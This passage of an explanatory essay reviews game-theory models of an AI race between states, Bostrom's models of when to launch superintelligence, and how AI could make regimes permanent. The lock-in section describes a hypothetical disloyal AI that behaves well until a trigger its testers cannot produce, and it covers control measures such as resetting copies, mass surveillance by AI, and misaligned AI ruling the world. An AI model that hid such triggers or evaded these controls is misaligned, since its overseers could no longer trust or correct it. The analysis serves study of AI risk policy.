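### A careful leader and a reckless laggard

With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice. It has little to gain by racing, and once *C* passes about 1.4 it stops whatever the laggard does. The laggard races until *C* reaches about 3.6, because racing against a leader that has stopped raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Between these two values, the leader stops and the laggard races, which is the Subversion world. Above 3.6 both stop, and there is no separate Trust world at this gap.

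Opponents of an American pause fear that a weaker rival would keep racing if the United States stopped. In the model, that fear can be reasonable, but the leader may still do better by stopping. At *C* = 2.5, stopping gives the leader 0.48 against a racing laggard, while racing gives it 0.37. The model's units don't correspond to chips or months, so nobody can say whether the real American lead is a gap of 0.2 or 0.02.

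Oddly, the laggard in this model is more tempted to race the further it falls behind. Racing costs it nothing, and it causes a catastrophe only if it wins, so even a hopeless competitor may as well try. In reality, a hopeless race would be very expensive. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of how states deploy risky technologies, gives a more plausible result: a laggard that isn't very capable, or whose rivalry with the leader is only moderate, holds back unless it catches up.

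A leader could also offer the laggard benefits for staying out. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions such a pact needs no outside enforcement. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, sharing lowers *W*. If sharing lowered *W* to 0.2, the laggard in this example would stop whenever the leader did, at any value of *C*.

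### Stopping without a halt

In the paper by Roussel and colleagues, "moratorium" means something milder than the treaties that MIRI and others have drafted. When both states "stop", one of them still builds superintelligence and wins the race, but with no risk. The states have in effect agreed to perfectly careful development that delays nothing anyone values and leaves each of two equal rivals with a 50% chance of the whole prize, terms that no treaty could offer.

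A real halt would probably need a higher *C*. Suppose it left each state in its present position, worth 0.5, and a state that broke it were sure to win. Breaking the halt would then be worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so keeping it would be better only if *C* were above 2.3, rather than 1.6. If a state valued its present position at only 0.2, the threshold would be 4.3. These values are invented, but they illustrate why a government unhappy with its place in the world has more reason to cheat.

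The 15% risk is also shaky. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, and an older survey in which the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Those surveys covered advanced AI in general, whereas the risk in the model should be the extra risk that comes from racing. The model also uses the same 0.15 for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. If racing carried a 5% risk and brought correspondingly less speed, the thresholds for equal rivals would be 2.9 and 5.2.

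The model has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would make a halt less likely. The modeled race also ends when one state wins. If the loser instead carries on and finishes its own system, the winner's precautions don't protect anyone from the loser's mistakes. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is more dangerous in a similar case, where the loser's precautions also affect the risk, because caution slows each state just as much but gives it less influence over the result.

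### Why the models disagree

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a simpler game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Two equal countries choose between a steady pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and a steady country has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*.

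The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival doesn't, is greater than *c*. If it is smaller, the game is a trust game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. RAND's model and the one by Roussel and colleagues give the same result here. If the prize is 1, the loser gets nothing, and the chance of winning at a steady pace is 18%, as in the example of equal rivals, the game changes when *c* reaches 0.32. This is also the expected cost of racing alone at the first threshold of 1.6.

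The models differ in what happens to a country whose rival is already racing. In RAND's model, that country suffers *c* whatever it does, so slowing down only reduces its chance of winning, and a race remains stable however large *c* becomes. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk depends on who wins, so a state that stops might still win and prevent the catastrophe. Their model therefore has a second threshold that RAND's lacks.

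Which assumption is better depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from the first superintelligence, how careful the winner is matters a great deal. If it comes from a war that the race provokes, or from a reckless loser that finishes its own system later, RAND's version is more accurate. The loser of a race doesn't have to shut down its data centres, so the second threshold looks less dependable, and a government should hesitate to count on a rival stopping unilaterally.

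*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, both players race if the winner's advantage is large enough, however terrible the shared catastrophe would be. In an older model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the developer who ignores safety. That assumption fits a product failure that ruins its maker better than it fits a loss of control.

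Emery-Xu and colleagues model who wins the race with the same mathematics as Roussel and colleagues, and both papers find that states are more cautious when winning depends more on luck. But Emery-Xu and colleagues value a disaster at zero, so a state with high enmity towards its rival sees the rival's victory as at best slightly better than a disaster. They also let states adjust safety by degrees. Their model is therefore useful for studying how much safety states will give up in a race, but it can't show when they would refuse to race.

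### Races with many moves

A single choice at the start is a poor model of a race that lasts for years. Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and both countries earn something from ordinary AI until then. Suppose accelerating alone would bring a net gain of 0.12 if AGI arrived in the current round. If the chance of arrival is 10%, a country has reason to keep a steady pace as long as doing so earns it about 0.013 more per round from ordinary AI than accelerating would. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be 0.12. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It may be hard from the start, since the faster country would probably earn more from ordinary AI.

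Countries can do better if they respond to each other's past behaviour. If each promises to accelerate permanently once the other does, the fear of losing a long period of steady returns can keep both from accelerating. This works best when AGI is still far off. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, adds risks that build up over time and finds that they too could create conditions for cooperation.

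The most hopeful result comes from Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which two firms advance together and each can stop for good while still earning from what it has built. Every advance raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends all profits for both. At each point, a firm weighs the percentage it could add to its profits by going a little further alone against the added risk. If another month would add 3% to its profits at a 1% risk of disaster, it continues. Once the gain no longer exceeds the risk, both firms stop. They need no treaty, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and then have no reason to continue.

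The firms stop when the danger begins to outweigh their profits, but people who could die might want them to stop much sooner. The result also requires each firm to see at once when the other stops and to be sure the other is rational. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing until disaster strikes can become stable. If firms suspect that a rival may be a fanatic who will never stop, the outcome depends on how much they trust each other to be rational. With little trust, the race always ends in disaster. With moderate trust, it may end in disaster or stop at once, and with a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

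At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can prevent an agreement to stop that slower detection would have allowed, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Very fast detection makes the agreement possible again.

This result is consistent with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, because their teams learn how capable a rival is, while the firms learn whether a rival has stopped. Inspectors would give governments the more useful kind of information by confirming that data centres are idle without revealing how capable the models inside them are.

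### What governments believe about the danger

A government acts on its own estimate of *C*, which may be wrong. Roussel and colleagues argue that these estimates are rising. They point to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks later that year, and to the AI safety institutes that followed.

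This is good evidence of concern, but weaker evidence about *C*, which is how bad the catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning. A government that comes to fear AI more and to want victory more may have the same *C* as before. Concern also hasn't grown steadily. Roussel and colleagues count President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as a sign of progress, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

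Disagreement about *C* can prevent a halt that one side wants. Suppose one of two equal rivals puts *C* at 4 and the other puts it at 1. The second races whatever the first does, so the first races too, even though it would prefer a joint halt. Both also race if each puts *C* at 4 but believes the other puts it at 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar effect when states differ in how much they mind a disaster. They assume that democracies mind more, and in their model a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing against an autocracy than against another democracy.

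A government that wants its rival to stop has reason to share evidence that AI could escape control, including embarrassing evidence from its own laboratories. It can share this evidence without revealing how advanced its own research is.

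## How much risk of catastrophe justifies delay

Game theory can show what a government should do given how much it fears a catastrophe, but how much risk justifies waiting is a separate question. The answer depends heavily on whose lives count. The *person-affecting view* counts only effects on people who already exist, while the *impersonal view* also counts the welfare of everyone who might live later. Human extinction is a disaster on both views, but the person-affecting view can favour launching superintelligence at a level of risk that would justify waiting for decades on the impersonal view.

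### Long delays for small reductions in risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the impersonal case for accepting delay in his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Humanity could last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a tiny share of the future that extinction would end. Each year of delay in spreading into space would still prevent a vast number of lives, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy.

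If the future lasts a billion years and each year is worth the same, ten million years are 1% of it, so losing them to delay is as bad as a 1% risk of losing the whole future. Using this comparison to justify delay also assumes that the future will be good, that merely possible people count as much as living ones, and that waiting lowers the risk.

Waiting also leaves humanity exposed to engineered pandemics and other dangers that a superintelligence might prevent. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* suggests that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined. That is a reasonable first guess, but it leaves out how fast safety improves. If researchers make no progress, delay prolongs exposure to the other dangers without reducing the risk from AI, however high that risk is.

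Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put the risk close to certainty in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train modern AI instead of designing it piece by piece, so they can't choose its goals precisely. A superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would have little reason to keep people alive and could easily take the resources people need. Developers couldn't learn from this failure, as engineers usually do, because nobody would survive it.

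They want a worldwide ban with no end date, as do their colleagues at MIRI who drafted a treaty. Bostrom thinks they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of people made far more intelligent by genetic engineering. Someone who shares their estimate of the danger hardly needs the impersonal view to support a ban, because a launch that is almost certain to kill everyone is also a bad bet for people alive today.

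### The gamble for people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes the person-affecting view. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. A healthy person of that age has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone whose risk stayed at that level would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching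 raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

So *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This threshold depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life afterwards were also twice as good, it would be 67%. When readers of the paper's forum version called the 1,400 figure arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that it partly was. He also said it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model, which shows only the level of risk at which average life expectancy stops rising.

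### How long to wait for safer systems

Safety research might lower the risk, so Bostrom next asks when to launch. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a constant rate *r*. For someone alive today, a launch at time *t* gives an expected remaining life of

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁.

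The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch time,

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or an immediate launch if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The table gives some of his results.

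| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | now | now | now | now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The paper gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but the formula gives 31.4, as a forum reader noticed.

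Long waits make sense in this model only if the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly. A short wait is enough if the risk falls fast, and if it hardly falls, most people would die waiting for a small improvement. With no progress, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately if the risk is 95% and never to launch if it is 99%. Nobody could measure that difference, and few people would want a policy to depend on it.

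### Discounting and risk aversion

Many people care less about a year of life the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as medium, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. The centuries after a successful launch then lose most of their weight. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to about 44% by his formulas. If life after the launch were twice as good, that threshold would rise to 72%. A large enough improvement in quality reverses the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the better life to begin sooner.

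Risk aversion also favours waiting. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. Bostrom represents this reluctance with a utility function in which extra years matter less the more a person already has. He sets its curvature at 0.26, a typical value from health economics that implies mild caution. Someone with this utility function would refuse the coin toss for a doubled life but accept it for about 2.6 times as much life, after discounting and adjusting for quality.

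The next table adds these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 50%, falls 1% a year | 50%, falls 10% a year | 80%, falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | now | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

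When the risk falls by 10% a year, the recommended delays are fairly similar. When it falls by only 1%, they range from none to almost three decades, so the recommendation depends on preferences about which people reasonably differ. Even with risk aversion, the chance that the recommended launch kills everyone is about 21% in the middle column and 48% in the left one.

### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

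Bostrom's preference for a late pause rests on a model that divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1 nobody has AGI yet, and safety improves at a moderate pace. In Phase 2 a developer has AGI and can decide how long to delay its launch.

In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of Phase 2, because researchers can now test the real system and use it to help with their work. It falls by 25% over the following year, then by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years. Over the next five, at 5% a year, it falls by less than a quarter of what remains.

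These figures lead almost directly to short pauses. If AGI arrives today and later progress is 5% a year, the best pause is 3.6 months at a 5% risk of catastrophe, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80%.

The case for haste arises when the decision-maker can also shorten Phase 1. Suppose AGI would normally take ten years, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The best choice in the model is then to reach AGI immediately and launch 1.3 years later. Under the paper's assumptions, the risk at launch would be about 26%, compared with about 16% after the normal schedule and a 1.3-year pause. In the model, ten years of deaths from other causes and of waiting for a better life are worse for people alive today than the extra ten percentage points of risk, but on the impersonal view the trade would be terrible.

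Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He assumes large early gains in Phase 2, which nobody has measured. His model also omits the danger that the system escapes during the pause. The pause would come when a developer had most to lose by stopping. Bostrom puts any developer's current lead at a few months, which is too short for a pause of 1.3 years unless rivals stop too.

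He also studies a version in which nobody knows the starting risk but developers can test the system. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is to launch sooner after passes and later after failures. In one scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, because reassuring results make an earlier launch worthwhile. These tests are weak, since a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone passes nine times out of ten.

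### One rule, two answers

A simpler rule shows why the two moral views diverge. Let *p* be the current risk of launching, *h* the yearly hazard of waiting and *r* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces *p*. Waiting a little longer loses *h* × (1 − *p*), the chance that something else goes wrong before a launch that would have succeeded. It gains *r* × *p*, the reduction in launch risk. The best time to launch is when the two are equal, or

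*p* / (1 − *p*) = *h* / *r*.

This ignores the value of the years before the launch, but the omission makes little difference when the years afterwards are worth far more. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) used the same rule to weigh the dangers of superintelligence against the protection it would give from other threats.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and safety work reduces it continuously at 10% a year. If the hazard of waiting is the 2.5% yearly death rate in Bostrom's model, the odds of catastrophe at launch should be 0.025/0.1, or one to four. That is a 20% risk, which the world would reach after about nine years. If only existential catastrophes count and the yearly hazard from other causes is 0.1%, the odds should be one to a hundred. That is a risk of about 1%, which would take about 39 years to reach.

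| Yearly rate of safety progress | Hazard of 2.5% (deaths of living people) | Hazard of 0.1% (existential catastrophe only) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now, at 50% risk | 170 years, at 9% |
| 10% | 9 years, at 20% | 39 years, at 1% |
| 50% | 4.7 years, at 5% | 11 years, at 0.2% |

The 0.1% hazard is an invented figure. If it were higher, perhaps because existing AI had made engineered pandemics easier, the impersonal view would favour an earlier launch too. It also favours launching at once if the risk is already well below 1%.

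The 2.5% hazard, based on an average of 40 remaining years of life, overstates how many people die each year now, because most deaths come late in life. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. With that hazard, the rule gives a wait of about 20 years instead of nine. The best wait is somewhere in between, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. So even someone who counts only the living has reason to wait longer than Bostrom's basic model implies.

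Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that it is rational for selfish actors who want to survive to accept larger risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A developer willing to launch at a 20% risk might hold back while the risk was 60%. Techniques that lowered it to 20% would remove that developer's reason to wait, even though the rest of humanity might want to wait until it was 1%.

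### Growing through a dangerous period

Another argument for speed can appeal to people who care mainly about future generations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later argued for an American lead in AI, published *Existential Risk and Growth* in 2020. As Bostrom summarises it, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build technologies that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they care less about another holiday or car and more about staying alive, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. Faster growth may raise the risk in the near term but bring the safer period sooner.

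In later work, Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell add that faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. They accept that acceleration can increase the total risk if policy fails badly enough or if the acceleration is itself dangerous.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts 50 years and carries a 1% risk each year. Humanity has a 61% chance of surviving it. If growth halves the period to 25 years without changing the yearly risk, the chance rises to 78%. But if the danger comes from each new invention and twice as many inventions arrive each year, the yearly risk doubles and the chance of survival stays at about 60%.

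The danger of superintelligence looks more like the second case, since most of it comes from a single step. Reaching that step sooner helps only if enough safety work is done by then. General economic growth could pay for that work, but growth concentrated in AI capabilities might outpace it. The model also assumes that society chooses its safety spending sensibly, which rivals in a race may fail to do.

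The economist Charles Jones has studied a planner who can use AI to speed up growth at a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom, how long the planner should run this AI depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept far more risk. Longer lives are therefore a stronger reason for haste than greater wealth, and that reason depends mostly on the interests of people alive now.

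### Unborn people and consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström, a long-standing admirer of Bostrom, was dismayed by the 2026 paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it counts only living people, although Bostrom's earlier work put great weight on the distant future. He also thinks Bostrom must take responsibility for choosing to study this view first and leaving the impersonal view for a later paper that may never appear.

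Bostrom replied to similar complaints on the forum that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible moral view and that its consequences are worth working out. He also said that governments spend much more on the living than on the distant future. His critics countered with climate policy and nuclear waste storage, and said that almost any politician would see it as a catastrophe if everyone on Earth became infertile, even if those now alive stayed happy. Both sides have a point, but a government can care much less about future people than about its own citizens and still refuse to gamble with the existence of all future people.

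One forum reader reran the basic model to see how much a little concern for future people would change its results. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best time to launch for people alive today is after eight months, which gives them an average of 1,120 more years of life. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. With the same sacrifice, every wait in Bostrom's basic table becomes at least four years. The method is crude, as the reader said, but it shows that the advice to launch immediately depends on giving future people almost no weight.

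People also want things that a count of healthy years doesn't measure. The researcher Jan Kulveit mentioned that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting while concern for elderly parents favours moving quickly, so the two may roughly cancel out. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis he had set aside. This matters because many living people have that wish.

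Häggström objects most strongly to the paper's silence on consent. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. In his view, overriding people's stated wishes to give them a 5% chance of a very long life is unacceptable paternalism.

On the forum, Bostrom replied to a related point that analysing the trade-offs can inform a decision without settling who should make it. That is fair, but the comparison with surgery still fails on consent. A patient can avoid the risk of an operation by refusing it, whereas nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Supporters of haste can answer that a ban also imposes a choice on dying people who would gladly accept the risk. A vote would at least give both groups a say.

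### Who would gain

The best time to launch differs greatly from person to person. In the earlier illustration, a very old person with a 10% chance of dying each year should favour launching at a 50% risk of catastrophe. A healthy 20-year-old should wait more than 17 years, because their yearly risk of dying will stay below 1% for much longer than that. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch. He argues that the best launch date is earlier if policy gives extra weight to the worst off.

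He rejects the idea that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but not that they would accept a large risk to their grandchildren's lives.

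Critics also asked who would receive the new medicine. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. But if a tenth of the population got the full benefit and everybody else gained nothing, the simple threshold would still be about 77%. That threshold is based on average life expectancy, however, and nine people in ten would have risked their lives for nothing. Bostrom leaves unequal access outside the paper's scope. His models also leave out survival under a permanent tyranny, which could be worse than an early death.

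One critic proposed a grimmer version of the same problem. Bostrom notes in the paper that the risk could stand for the expected share of humanity killed. The simplest model would then also favour killing 97% of people for certain if the remaining 3% gained slightly more life in total than the others lost. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, yet humanity would survive it, and probably wouldn't survive taking a 97% risk of extinction. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected result is the same, and that the killing would produce very unequal outcomes. These are good reasons to treat the cases differently, but the model includes neither.

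### Whether waiting makes AI safer

The results of the delay models depend on how waiting changes the two rates. Medicine could lower the death rate without superintelligence. Several forum critics thought the paper should have estimated how likely this is, since it could mean far fewer deaths during a long wait. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but said progress had been slow. In an extreme case in his tables, death rates fall to the level of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI exists. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause then grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, and to 14.9 years if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%.

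The rate of safety progress matters at least as much, and it depends on the kind of pause. The fast early safety gains that Bostrom describes require a developer to have a dangerous system, keep it contained and spend months on safety while others wait. A moratorium that stops large training runs would probably produce less safety progress per year, though it might last many more years.

A reader wondered whether the model would recommend the same delay every year, so that launch never came. It would if safety didn't improve, and a wait that began as a few years could become permanent. But improving safety would eventually bring risk down to the level at which the rule allows launch.

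The rule also gives the minimum rate of progress that makes waiting worthwhile. At a 20% risk of catastrophe and a 2.5% yearly death rate, the risk has to fall by at least 10% a year. If we count only existential catastrophes, with a yearly hazard of 0.1%, a fall of 0.4% a year is enough.

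## How advanced AI could make values or regimes permanent

Bostrom's models of delay leave out the possibility that people survive superintelligence but end up under a government that nobody can ever remove. No government in history has come close to lasting forever. Whether AI could make one permanent depends on what ended the earlier ones.

### Why past regimes ended

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) reviews the main ways states have lost power or changed their values. The causes in the table come from that paper, but not all the examples do.

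| Cause | Example | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers die | Soviet and Chinese communism changed most when a new leader took over | Medicine might end ageing, and AI officials wouldn't age |
| Supporters defect | Romania's army abandoned Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 | AI soldiers and officials might never defect |
| Subjects revolt | Enslaved people in Haiti defeated French troops and won independence in 1804 | Surveillance and automated police could stop a revolt early |
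| Foreign rivals win | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Beliefs drift | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A regime could store its original values and block new ideas |

Finnveden and colleagues cite a then unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that if dictators did not age, they would stay in power only four years longer on average.

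MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that even a dictator needs a coalition of people to run the state and put down uprisings, and that those people can turn against him. AI officials and robot soldiers that obeyed every order would free him from this dependence.

Foreign countries can also weaken a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Nobody could make that comparison under a worldwide tyranny.

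To make a regime permanent, AI would have to remove nearly all the things that could end it. A country with a perfectly loyal robot army could still lose a war, and a world government with human soldiers could still face a mutiny.

### The case that permanence is feasible

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. By AGI they mean AI that does every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They claim only that such institutions would be technically feasible, not that anyone will build one or that it would be feasible as soon as AGI arrived.

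An institution that wanted to make its values permanent would need an exact record of them. Writing is a poor way to keep one, since nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of a new technology. An AI system could learn the wishes of the institution's founders in great detail and apply them to cases the founders never considered. If scientists learned to copy a human brain in software, the institution could keep copies of the founders' minds and consult them.

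Digital copying would also prevent small errors from building up. If each stored copy has a 1% chance of an error in a given place, a majority vote among three independent copies will be wrong there about 0.03% of the time, and among five about 0.001%. A fire could destroy a computer, but copies on other continents would survive.

The institution would then need staff to act on these values. Human staff want pay, status and safety as well as what their employer wants. In the scenario Finnveden and colleagues describe, the institution would replace them with aligned AI systems, which might make mistakes but would never set out to undermine it.

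They think this is easier than the alignment problem as researchers usually describe it. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence. A dominant institution could ban competing AI and take the time to use slow, expensive safety methods. The AI also wouldn't need to match the founders' values perfectly, because a ruler might prefer an AI that roughly preserved those values to many generations of human heirs.

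The AI staff would also have to stay aligned, but they would need to keep learning about the world, and what they learned might change their goals. To guard against this, the institution could regularly restore them to an earlier, well-tested state. For a hard decision, it could start several fresh copies of its original AI judge, brief each one differently and compare their answers. On a long research project, copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new idea.

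A majority vote among copies would correct random drift, but it wouldn't help against an argument that persuaded every copy. The institution could respond by keeping its systems away from such arguments. In the extreme case, it could stop philosophy, science and all social change.

Tests of loyalty would have gaps too, because a disloyal system could behave well until it saw a signal that its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore also use tools that read a system's internal states, and supervise the system whenever it received a kind of input that nobody could have tested.

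They consider natural disasters a minor threat. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of a natural disaster causing human extinction or a permanent collapse this century at about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving them for a million years. AI systems should do better, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power. To outlast the Earth itself, the institution would have to spread into space.

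The remaining threats to the institution are human opponents and rival AI. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power and can make as many loyal AI workers as it needs. It could then assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's output. If the price fell tenfold each decade, the cost would be $7 trillion a year after 20 years, which a much richer world could afford.

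Finnveden and colleagues doubt such thorough surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for parts of space outside its control.

They regard the arguments about storing values and resisting disruption as solid. They are less certain about alignment and drift, because they can't rule out every possible source of change. They are most confident that a society could remain stable for a few million years on Earth, since it could do so by giving up all growth and progress. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless aliens intervene.

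People could store values without solving alignment, but they couldn't rely on AI to carry out those values or keep them stable. Using AI to defend against opponents also depends on alignment, because an army of unreliable machines would threaten its owner. If nobody solves alignment, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to eventually rule the world. Progress in alignment therefore makes loss of control less likely, but it also makes a permanent human tyranny easier to build.

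### Why someone might build it, and how

Even a small yearly chance of lock-in adds up. If the chance were 0.1% a year (an invented figure), the cumulative chance over a thousand years would be about 63%. Founders could also lock in a regime without setting out to make it permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AGI could speed up technology and politics so much that rulers would need far more stable institutions just to stay in power for their own lifetimes. Once they had built such institutions, making them last for centuries instead of decades might take little extra effort.

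MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several tools such rulers could use. For example, a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI staff with fresh copies. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions last for centuries partly because people can copy a text unchanged. With the snapshot, a regime could also copy the officials who apply the text.

AI could also make promises binding. Two countries could build a treaty's limits into their automated armies and let each other verify this, or they could have a third-party AI enforce the treaty. Neither would have to trust the other, but the treaty might stay in force even after both regretted it.

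A world government could come about if one country outgrew all the others combined, or if the major powers agreed to set one up to manage rapid change. Without foreign competitors, its constitution could last for an extremely long time, but its drafters might have to write it in a hurry. In a thought experiment by MacAskill and Moorhouse, the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times as fast, so the United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear within eight months.

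People might also lock in their own values. With better neuroscience, a religious believer could alter his brain so that he was much less likely to lose his faith, and then do the same to his children.

### Lock-in that nobody chooses

Values could also become fixed gradually, without anyone planning it. AI systems learn from people's opinions and then influence those opinions, so the same views may keep circulating.

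*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) begins with a mathematical model of this feedback, in which one AI and *N* − 1 users all try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps making noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate, which is based partly on the users' estimates. The users count the same evidence twice. A user tells the AI what she thinks, hears her view back as part of its answer and takes this as independent confirmation. She becomes more confident, and the AI then learns from her greater confidence.

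Let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and *λ*₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's, with 1 meaning full trust. The group becomes certain of a wrong answer when

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1.

Otherwise its estimates approach the truth. With 100 users, lock-in occurs if both weights are slightly above 0.1.

The level of trust needed for lock-in looks very low because the AI in this model adds up the confidence of all its users. If it averaged their confidence instead, it would give each of 100 users a weight of 0.01, and lock-in would occur only if users gave the AI's beliefs more than full weight. The risk of lock-in therefore depends heavily on how real AI systems combine what they learn from people, which the model doesn't establish.

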